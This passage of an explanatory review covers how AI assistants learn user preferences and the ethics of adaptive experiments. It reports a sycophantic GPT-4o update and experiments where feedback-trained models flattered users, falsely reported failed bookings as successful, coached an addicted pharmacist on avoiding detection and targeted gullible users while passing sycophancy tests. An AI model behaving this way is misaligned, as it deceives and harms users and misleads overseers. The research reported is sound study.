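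Asking can also make the reply worse. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), the source of CAPE's problems and users, had 21 language models question users and adapt their replies. In 29 percent of cases, the adapted replies matched the users' preferences less well than generic ones did. The models asked an average of 1.4 of the five questions allowed. Their accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.5 percent.

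### Choosing between two replies

People often find it easier to recognise what they like than to describe it. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, therefore generate a pool of 20 texts or 40 images and ask the user to choose between two at a time. They aim to find, in as few comparisons as possible, the reply that the user is most likely to prefer to the model's default one. The theory behind the method uses the same formula for choices as Jeon and colleagues, in which people are more likely to pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one. Each round pairs the reply that looks best so far with the one that could beat it by the most, given the preferences that are still plausible. The questions stop once no other reply could be more than slightly better than the current best.

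To learn a user's preferences quickly, the method assumes that every choice is free of error. If two dishes differ only in spiciness and the user picks the spicier one, the method rules out every preference for milder food. But someone who picks the better option 95 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of making at least one mistake in ten comparisons. Pădurean and colleagues reply that people usually have clear and stable preferences within a short session. Their method also did well in simulations with users who made random errors.

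They then tested it on 960 people recruited online, some of whom asked what to cook for dinner. Among those following their own taste, 86 percent preferred the method's final suggestion to the default after ten comparisons. The figure was 77 percent when the comparisons were random and 44 percent for a suggestion picked at random. With images, after 20 comparisons, the figures were 82 percent for the method and 79 percent for random comparisons, a difference that could easily be chance. The method's advantage was larger among participants who played an assigned character, so tests with scripted users may overstate it.

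The method has no term for harm, and it could not learn one from comparisons alone. Under the formula, the chance of choosing one reply over another depends only on the difference between their values, so lowering every value by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities. Someone allergic to peanuts choosing between two peanut dishes may give the same answer as someone who would enjoy both. To learn which replies are unacceptable, an assistant needs a different kind of answer, like the "very bad" rating in the exoskeleton experiment.

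*Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to avoid asking users for comparisons their earlier answers have already settled. A language model scores each reply on correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning. If the user once preferred a reply that was two points more correct and one point less clear, the method infers that this user would prefer the same trade-off again. It discards replies that lose to another on every rule inferred so far, then asks the user about a pair on which the rules conflict. It uses the answers to retrain the chatbot.

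The aim is to improve the chatbot as much as possible per comparison, and it again includes no term for harm. On one standard test, the retrained model beat a reference model 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.0 percent for a model given ordinary training with the same number of comparisons. The language model Kimi-K3 stood in for the user, and no person took part. To test personalisation, the researchers replaced Kimi-K3 with three other language models in turn.

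The method also ignores an answer when every existing rule contradicts it by more than a set margin. This is a sensible protection against slips, but the method can't distinguish a slip from a change of mind.

### Judging outcomes that have not happened

Some older work does consider harm. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), Reddy, Dragan and colleagues present ReQueST, a four-step method in which people judge invented outcomes before the software takes any action.

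1. The software learns a simulator of its surroundings, for example from recordings of random movement.
2. It uses the simulator to invent sequences of events, and the user labels each step "good", "neutral" or "unsafe".
3. It trains a model to predict the labels, and repeats the second step until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
4. Only then does it act.

The software looks for four kinds of sequence to show the user: those whose labels it predicts with the least confidence, those unlike anything the user has labelled before, those it predicts the user will like most, and those it predicts are worst. The predicted favourites can expose bad behaviour that the software has wrongly rated as good. The predicted worst are included because disasters are rare in ordinary experience.

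An email assistant could use the same idea. Before sending any messages, it might describe accepting a meeting that clashes with a school play, or forwarding a salary letter to the whole team, and the user could label either action unsafe.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a trap. It learned to recognise every unsafe position, and the finished agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from real movements failed 75 percent of the time. The task favoured ReQueST because the other agents trained in a corner far from the trap and rarely came across it. A computer supplied the labels, so the test does not show how reliably people judge invented events.

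An "unsafe" label lowers an action's value but does not forbid the action. The value is

P(good) × *R*(good) + P(neutral) × *R*(neutral) + P(unsafe) × *R*(unsafe),

where each *R* is a number that the designers choose. If these are 1, 0 and −10, an action with a 95 percent chance of being good and a 5 percent chance of being unsafe is worth 0.45, so the software prefers it to doing nothing. At −20 the value is −0.05 and the software holds back. Escalation with overdose control would instead set a limit on the 5 percent itself.

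Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that the software may run into unsafe situations while collecting data to build the simulator, and they suggest learning from careful human demonstrations instead. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues did this in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), for a video game in which an agent collects apples near a cliff edge. Twenty people explored the game for a total of 160 hours, trying not to fall, and rating invented clips took another ten hours. The agent's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial and error, and most of the remaining falls were the human players' mistakes.

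That took 170 hours of work for a game with three apples. A language model can describe a clash between two appointments with much less work, but predicting how a particular colleague will take a cancellation is harder than predicting a fall. The most informative cases may also be strange and hard for users to judge. In a car-racing game, ReQueST worked best when the invented sequences stayed realistic.

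### Tiring questions

So far, asking has looked nearly free. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, put a price on it. They charge an assistant for each question according to the formula

1 + reading effort + avoidability,

where the last two terms run from 0 to 1. A clear question that only the user can answer costs about 1. A confusing question whose answer is already in the conversation costs nearly 3.

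Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they found the conversation with the higher burden score more tiring 75 percent of the time. Pointless questions explained most of this, and the length of the questions hardly mattered. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and may have judged the burden differently from a user trying to get something done.

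Zhang and colleagues then limited how many questions eight language models could ask simulated customers. A limit of three questions cut the total cost by 36 percent and kept 80 percent of the benefit of asking. A limit of one cut the cost by 73 percent but kept only 49 percent of the benefit. Just telling the models to ask sparingly cut the cost by 16 percent.

Asking more questions did not always help a model learn more. In telecoms support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over asking none, while the newer GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Users can also set the limit themselves. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) asked people up to 15 questions about a picture they wanted to recreate and let them stop whenever they liked, much as a volunteer can leave a trial.

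### Questions that make people less careful

Asking questions also has a less obvious drawback, which appears after the user has answered. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat, each with three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three replies, two of which broke one of the requirements. For example, one reply proposed a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the participant needed it installed within one.

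| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants who had answered questions were also more satisfied and felt better understood. Some of their extra acceptance was reasonable, because the assistant fitted its replies to their answers, while the other group got options picked at random. But both groups had the requirements on the screen, and a lock that arrives a week late is little use even if it suits someone's taste.

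Participants were especially likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered. They accepted 60 percent of replies with a fault there, compared with 43 percent when the fault was elsewhere. Better fit may again explain part of the gap, but participants also pointed out the fault less often (23 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent). An assistant that treats acceptance as proof of a good reply would therefore overestimate the quality of its replies after asking questions.

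The experiment also shows that what people say about themselves can be far from what they do. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI, yet participants opened the sources for fewer than half the replies. They may be more careful with their own money, but an assistant that asked them how closely they would supervise it would probably get too optimistic an answer.

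Preferences have the same problem. The people who compared dinner suggestions judged descriptions of meals they didn't have to cook or eat. A person's wishes also depend on the situation. In an example from Li and colleagues, a woman wants technical language when she is studying medicine and plain language when she is the patient. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that real users can be inconsistent and change over time, which testing with simulated users does not capture.

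### Leading questions and private answers

An assistant's questions can also attribute preferences to users that they never expressed. Bose and colleagues trained one questioner with a simulated user who elaborated on every answer. In the example they print, all five questions made this mistake, using some form of "You mentioned". The simulated user went along with it, so training did not correct the habit. A real person might object, or might accept the false premise and leave the assistant with a record of a preference they do not hold.

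Answers can also reveal more than the user intended. The calculation that predicts a liking for jokes from an answer about tone would predict health or debt equally well if the profiles included them. Declining to answer a question would offer little protection if the user's other answers revealed the same information. Bose and colleagues warn that even a few questions carry privacy risks, and they call for consent and the removal of identifying details. Their experiments could not measure the risk because the users were invented and had no private information to expose.

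### Whether asking is easier to undo

The questions themselves do little harm compared with a wrong action. A pointless question wastes a few seconds, and a user can correct a mistaken profile, but correcting it afterwards won't recover a deleted folder or take back a resignation letter. Someone deciding whether an assistant may cancel appointments should much prefer ten questions about imaginary cancellations to one real cancellation made as a test.

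It is weaker in two cases. A user cannot take back a private fact once the assistant has passed it on. And when an answer leads directly to an action, asking first doesn't make the action easier to undo, and the user may now check it less carefully. The participants who accepted the late lock lost nothing because nobody ordered it, but an assistant that could spend money would have bought it when they clicked.

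Some of this is avoidable. Bose and colleagues recommend telling users when a reply relies on inferred preferences and letting them correct the inferences. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, every planted fault contradicted a requirement the user had already stated, so an assistant could have caught it by checking its reply against what the user had said, without asking the user another question.

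## Approval as the measure in the GPT-4o update and a chatbot trial

The people who answered an assistant's questions about smart locks and flats were happier with its replies but accepted more of its mistakes. A company that trains an assistant on such approval may produce one that pleases its users without helping them. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week.

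### Four days of flattery

ChatGPT ran on a model called GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update works. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves.

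The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave the model fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

An invented example shows how a change in weights can do this. Suppose a candid reply scores 6 out of 10 on the other signals and a flattering one scores 4, while users rate the candid reply 6 and the flattering one 9. If users' ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, the candid reply wins 6 to 5. At 50 percent, the flattering reply wins 6.5 to 6. OpenAI does not give the real weights in either of its two accounts.

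Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard test questions, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

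The trial with users was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and how much people used the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, and a larger trial would only have measured the same approval more precisely. The testers, like the doctors in the gemcitabine trial, noticed something that was not being measured.

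OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

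The fuller account lists changes to the release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when trials with users look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the process.
- The impressions of expert testers count for more.
- Some updates go first to users who volunteer to test them.
- The company announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

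The first three changes address the actual failure. Volunteer testing would help less if the company again mainly asked testers whether they liked the model.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account reports retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from users' ratings.

### Finding the users who reward harm

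Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had isolated the effect of ratings in a series of experiments, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on users' ratings. Other language models played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. The retrained model then held new conversations for the next round.

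There were four settings:

- In therapy conversations, users with a harmful habit gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed. Users could not see this, and gave low ratings when the model admitted it.
- In advice conversations, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. If they did try it, they enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.
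- In political conversations, users liked the model to agree with them.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. The model claimed that failed bookings had gone through. When a simulated pharmacist with a gambling addiction talked about selling medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets, the model called the plan clever and gave advice on avoiding detection. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, developed similar problems.

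Not every user would realistically reward replies that encourage their habits, so Williams and colleagues varied the share who did in the therapy setting. They called these users "gameable". The others gave such replies low ratings. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It could distinguish the two groups by background notes, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

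To see why so few users are enough, suppose the 2 percent rate encouragement at 9 and honest advice at 4, while everyone else rates them at 2 and 8.

| How the model behaves | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 7.92 |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouraging only with the 2 percent | 8.02 |

Targeting increases approval however small the group is, provided the model can identify its members. The average rating also rises slightly, so a company that tracked only the average would think the model had improved. In the naptumomab trial, the overall toxicity rate similarly hid the overdosing of kidney patients.

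The model learned to target gullible users without being told who they were. In one test the background notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it did from descriptions of gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" made it more careful at first. In another test nothing distinguished the users at the start, so the model had to rely on what they said during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users. It also did so in 20 percent of conversations with the others, because it sometimes misjudged people who would never have rewarded harmful advice.

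Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when this made up as much as 75 percent of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence. Those tests were also poor at detecting the problem. When 2 percent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same on them as the original.

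The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to deceptively trying to talk users out of booking. A customer would soon discover a missing ticket, but might never realise that the assistant had discouraged them from travelling because its software was broken.

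No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up, such as the booking tool that always fails, are unrealistic. They argue that it is enough for a small minority of real users to rate replies in this way, which seems a safe assumption. It is less clear how quickly the same thing would happen in a commercial model, where ratings are one of many reward signals. The GPT-4o update shows only that ratings can shift such a model towards flattery in general, and OpenAI did not report any targeting.

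In these experiments, the model exploited flaws in how people rate replies without having to change what they wanted. The customer who received a false confirmation still wanted a ticket. Finding out whether a chatbot can change what people want requires real people and more time.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report randomised trials in which the dose was how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They controlled the dose with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B as it processed text. The vector made the model warmer and more personal, with humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience. Multiplying the vector by a larger number strengthened the effect, and multiplying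 it by a negative number made the model cold and formal.

The five doses were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, with little loss of coherence.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population, and assigned about 400 to each dose. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half, chosen at random, discussed emotional and personal matters, and the rest discussed British policy. The researchers also randomly gave half the participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, but the memory made little difference. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

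The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (0.5 or 1) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (−0.5 or −1). The scales run from 0 to 100, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Difference with the relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How likeable it was, monthly average | 5.4 points higher |
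| How helpful it was, monthly average | No detectable difference |
| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points higher |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Emotional health after four weeks | No detectable difference |
| Social health after four weeks | No detectable difference |

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a relationship-seeking dose of 0.5 and lower at 1, where the chatbot seems to have put some people off. A designer who found the level of attachment acceptable at full strength therefore could not assume that half strength was safer. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as the chatbot at a dose of about 0.28. Newer models were more relationship-seeking,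 which was bringing them closer to the peak at 0.5.

The trial also tested whether liking (how pleasant an experience is) and wanting (the urge to have it again) would diverge. In addiction, people can increasingly want something while enjoying it less. The relationship-seeking chatbot became less engaging by 0.17 points per session, while the cold one became more engaging by 0.19. Participants' sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster at higher doses.

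So liking and wanting did diverge, but only slightly. A fall of 0.17 points per session adds up to about 3 points out of 100 over the month. Sadness increased mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness then is little evidence of addiction.

Kirk and colleagues also found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23 percent of participants. This pattern was more common with the relationship-seeking chatbot, by about one extra person in every 23. The difference was about one extra person in every 11 between people who discussed emotional matters with that chatbot and people who discussed policy with a cold one. However, the classification uses only the direction of the two trends, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed.

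People's answers about future AI companionship are better evidence that the chatbot changed what they wanted. The researchers asked the same question before the trial and adjusted for the earlier answers. Because they assigned the doses at random, the difference of 5.8 points is probably an effect of the chatbot. The change seems to require repeated use, since a single session had no detectable effect a month later.

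People did not appear to benefit much. Conversations with the relationship-seeking chatbot lifted their mood slightly more, but this benefit shrank over the month. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but a very small average effect. It does not rule out serious harm to a few vulnerable people, or effects that take longer than four weeks to appear. Participants who discussed emotional matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy.

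A company that relied on complaints and satisfaction surveys would have missed all of this. Every conversation had a "Report Harm" button, but participants used it only for technical problems, and 93 percent said they enjoyed the study.

The results support OpenAI's diagnosis that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. The relationship-seeking chatbot's advantage in engagement ratings was almost three times as large in the first session as in the twentieth. The friendlier doses also made the model more sycophantic in separate tests. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would correct the overreliance on early ratings. But if a month of use changes what people want, their satisfaction at the end partly reflects wishes they developed by using the chatbot.

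### An AI that changes the preferences it learns from

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out this problem mathematically. Most methods of value learning assume that a person's preferences stay fixed while the AI learns them. Carroll and colleagues instead let the score for each action depend on θ, the person's state of mind at the time, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI trained on ratings as they come in tries to maximise

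*R*(action 1, judged by θ₁) + *R*(action 2, judged by θ₂) + … ,

and its own actions can change θ. It can therefore raise the total either by serving the person's current wishes better or by giving them wishes that are easier to satisfy.

In one example, an AI can recommend conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes the first recommendation and scores it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later one +100. If leaving Bob alone scores 0, three recommendations score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An AI that plans three steps ahead to maximize its total score will therefore convert him.

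Neither a short planning horizon nor a long one removes every reason for an AI to influence people. Stopping the AI from planning ahead would be safer in Bob's case, but some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks today and erodes the user's trust later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead would choose it, while one that looks further would not.

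Another possibility is to change which preferences count. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any requests for junk food, and she later orders a burger. The assistant has to decide which of her wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight general answers and find a weakness in each.

| Preferences that count | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
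| Those they have at the end, looking back | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those they had at the start | The AI may keep them from changing their minds |
| Those they would have had without the AI | The AI cannot help them develop better ones, and may still influence them |
| Those at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
| Those at the next moment only | Influence that works immediately still pays |
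| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often the only plan they all accept is to do nothing |

Ordinary training on human ratings is closest to the second answer, since people judge a reply after reading it. The third can go wrong, even though it looks like the natural way to respect someone's wishes. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his initial wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

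The last answer is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. An AI may follow a plan only if, for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

expected score of the plan under θ ≥ expected score of doing nothing under θ.

This protects Bob, because he objects to conspiracy theories before he is converted to them. It would also stop an assistant from helping Alice with her diet if she could come to resent the help.

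The analysis assumes that the AI already knows all of a person's possible preferences and how each action would change them, which a real assistant would also have to learn. The difficulty remains even with this knowledge, so asking better questions or reading reactions more accurately would not remove it.

### The objection that all useful advice changes preferences

A good piano teacher changes what a pupil enjoys, and a patient may see a therapist to change what they want. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be the whole purpose of an AI tutor or therapist. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable". They object that Carroll and colleagues' rule becomes trivial, because doing nothing always satisfies it and would often be the only option that did.

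They also point out that measuring preferences can change them. In an experiment by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, people liked a medical treatment more when told how many patients survived than when told how many died, although the odds were the same. So an assistant that asks before it acts still has some influence over the answer.

Much everyday advice changes a person's choice without changing what they care about. If an assistant tells a user who is about to book a flight that the train is quicker, the user may switch because they already wanted to arrive early. In Carroll and colleagues' mathematics, this still counts as influence because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, so a ban on influence would stop the assistant from mentioning the train.

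The objection is convincing against a ban, but it does not make approval a good test of whether the influence was welcome. Bob approves of the conspiracy theories once he believes them, just as a pupil who has come to love the piano approves of the lessons, so their ratings look the same. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about their own example, which can describe desirable influence if the story is changed but the numbers are not. An algorithm given only the numbers cannot distinguish the two stories.

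*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, divides value changes into legitimate and illegitimate ones, and argues that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. This describes the goal well, but someone still has to decide which changes are legitimate. The danger of illegitimate change is greatest with assistants that learn about one person in detail. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports such assistants but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts a user's wishes towards commercially or politically valuable ends while appearing to serve the user's own wishes.

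Kanwal and Tran propose letting an AI influence a person within limits. It would try to improve the person's wellbeing, subject to caps on how far it may shift their preferences, how much conflict it may create between their short-term wants and their deeper values, and how much they may regret the outcome. The cap on regret does little for Bob, because regret is measured against his preferences at the end, when he has none. The other caps would have to protect him. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that to enforce those caps, the AI would need to estimate preferences and beliefs it cannot observe directly. They sketch the mathematics but have not tested it.

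Another approach is to judge replies by a standard other than the user's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in those norms should help negotiate them. Any reasonable norm for a therapist would forbid helping the pharmacist steal, however highly she rated the reply. A written norm is not enough, though, if no one tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but the company released the flattering model because none of its tests checked for sycophancy.

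Kirk and colleagues measured participants' health separately from whether they liked the chatbot. They could also attribute the extra demand for AI companionship to the chatbot, because other participants had talked to a colder one. An assistant with a single user has no comparison group, so if the user wants more of its company in April than in March, the assistant cannot determine whether it caused the change.

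## Ethical review of adaptive experiments on users

A dose-finding rule can limit how often a trial harms its participants, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and the participants have to agree to take it. In medicine, ethics committees (institutional review boards in the United States) oversee both the risk and the consent. Companies that experiment on the users of their software usually don't need a committee's approval.

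### What review adds to statistics

An ethics committee reads a trial's protocol before anyone joins, and can reject it or ask for changes. A statistician designing a cancer trial may take a target toxicity rate of 33 percent as given, but the committee asks whether these patients should face that risk and whether the researchers could learn the same thing with less risk.

Participants must then give informed consent, which means agreeing voluntarily after the researchers have explained the purpose, risks and alternatives. The researchers should also tell them anything new that might change their minds. Biotrial does not seem to have done this in Rennes when the first volunteer went to hospital. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, which protects them from harms that nobody defined in advance.

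Many larger trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of outside experts who review the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Small early trials often do not have one.

Investigators who want to change the protocol normally have to go back to the ethics committee. The committee knows no more than anyone else about an untried treatment, so its approval is not evidence that the treatment is safe.

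### What Phase I patients can expect

Critics of Phase I cancer trials have long pointed to a response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink substantially) of about 5 percent, but more recent rates are higher. *Early drug development in solid tumours*, by Chihara, Lin and colleagues (2022), covers 13,847 patients in trials sponsored by the US National Cancer Institute. The response rate rose from 9.6 percent in 2000–2005 to 18.0 percent in 2013–2019, while deaths caused by treatment stayed at about 0.7 percent. *First-In-Human Phase 1 Clinical Trials* cites a similar rate, 19.8 percent, for trials published in 2014 and 2015.

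The averages combine cancers with very different response rates. *Risk and surrogate benefit for pediatric Phase I trials in oncology*, a 2018 analysis of trials in children, found a response rate of 27.9 percent for blood cancers and 3.2 percent for solid tumours. *Contemporary Characteristics and Outcomes of Pediatric Oncology Patients*, a smaller 2025 study, found responses in 25.2 percent of 242 treatment episodes. A response is also a modest benefit, because a tumour can shrink without the patient living any longer.

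Even patients who know these figures may misunderstand what the trial is for. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and colleagues used the term "therapeutic misconception" for participants' assumption that doctors choose each part of their care for their benefit, as in ordinary treatment. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* points out that in a 3+3 trial, a patient's dose depends on when they join and may later prove too low to work. Pentz and colleagues interviewed 95 participants in Phase I cancer trials for a 2012 study and found that 68 percent had the misconception.

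Someone who understands that the trial exists to find a dose, and joins hoping to benefit because an 18 percent chance is better than none, has made no mistake. The misconception undermines consent because someone who holds it has agreed to something other than what will happen.

Software that personalises itself can lead to the same misunderstanding. Users may reasonably assume that everything it does is its best guess at what they need, when it does some things partly to learn from their reactions.

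### A learning algorithm that a review board approved

The trial of Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth, shows how an algorithm can keep changing its behaviour under ordinary medical oversight. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 79 participants from dental clinics in Los Angeles, who each took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day, an algorithm decided whether to send a prompt to their phone, such as feedback on their brushing or news of a small gift to their favourite charity.

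The algorithm used a version of Thompson sampling, the method that Aziz and colleagues adapted for dose-finding. It estimated how much a prompt would improve the person's brushing, given the time of day, their recent brushing, how many prompts they had recently received and whether they had opened the app the day before. It turned the estimate into a probability, then sent the prompt with that probability. Every Sunday it updated its estimates using everyone's data.

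Brushing quality for each session was

min(seconds of brushing − seconds of pressing too hard, 180).

The algorithm was designed to maximise brushing quality minus a penalty for sending prompts to someone who had recently received many. The penalty stood in for the burden on the participant, which the toothbrush could not measure. It was an estimate of how much one prompt would weaken later ones, so a message that annoyed someone without affecting their brushing would have counted as harmless.

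The trial's funder, the US National Institutes of Health, requires researchers to register trials publicly in advance. The entry for this one, *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* (2022), appeared ten months before the main trial began. It states that an algorithm would make prompts more likely where they seemed to help and less likely where they did not. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Oralytics Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, list what else the team settled beforehand, including

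- the information the algorithm could use about each person;
- the definition of success and the penalty for too many prompts;
- the starting assumptions, which came from nine people in a pilot study;
- the weekly update; and
- a warm-up period, lasting until after the fifteenth participant had started, in which the algorithm chose prompts using only those starting assumptions.

The review board at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the protocol and the consent procedures. The algorithm's behaviour could then change every week without new approval, because the rule for changing it stayed the same. The gemcitabine investigators had to return to their board for each redesign because they were changing the rule itself. Trella and colleagues give a scientific reason for holding the rule fixed: otherwise nobody could tell afterwards what treatment participants had received. A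 fixed rule also means that participants could in principle learn before joining how the app would treat them.

Some of the fixed choices deserved close review. In the pilot, the estimated baseline effect of a prompt on brushing was negative, and large enough to pass the team's own threshold for importance. The team set it to zero, reasoning that a prompt should either help or do nothing. They also halved the uncertainty around that zero, so the algorithm would need more evidence before concluding that prompts backfired. The negative estimate may well have been noise, since the pilot had only nine people, but setting it to zero was still an assumption about harm. It appeared in a table of statistical settings, where a board member without training in statistics would be unlikely to find it.

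The team also kept the probability of sending a prompt away from 0 and 1 so that they could compare outcomes with and without one. Participants therefore kept receiving some prompts that the algorithm predicted would be useless. This is harmless enough with toothbrushing, but someone with the therapeutic misconception would not realize it was happening.

### What broke, and what nobody was watching

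*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible failures by urgency. A red problem affects participants directly or ruins the data, for example when participants get far too many prompts or none. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or from using its latest rule. A green problem needs only a written record so that statisticians can allow for it later. Staff checked the number of prompts per person on a dashboard every day, and the software emailed the engineers when it detected a fault.

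Each morning, the system drew up a schedule of prompts for each participant's remaining days and sent it to their phone. The system had three fallbacks, and the team needed all of them. If the phone lost contact, it followed the last schedule it had received. If the system could not make a schedule, it sent each prompt with 50% probability. If data arrived damaged, the system stored them but did not learn from them.

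| Problem | Participants affected | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm offline, 16–17 November 2023 | 23 | Phones used the last schedule |
| Algorithm offline, 24–25 January 2024 | 24 | Phones used the last schedule |
| Database unreadable, on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompts at random |
| App data missing, on eight days | 1 each day | No learning from those data |

The automatic checks missed another fault. Early in the trial, staff noticed on the dashboard that very few participants had any prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had sent out blank schedules because it had not waited long enough for the algorithm's answers. The engineers fixed this the next business day. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that such failures can spread "rapidly and silently".

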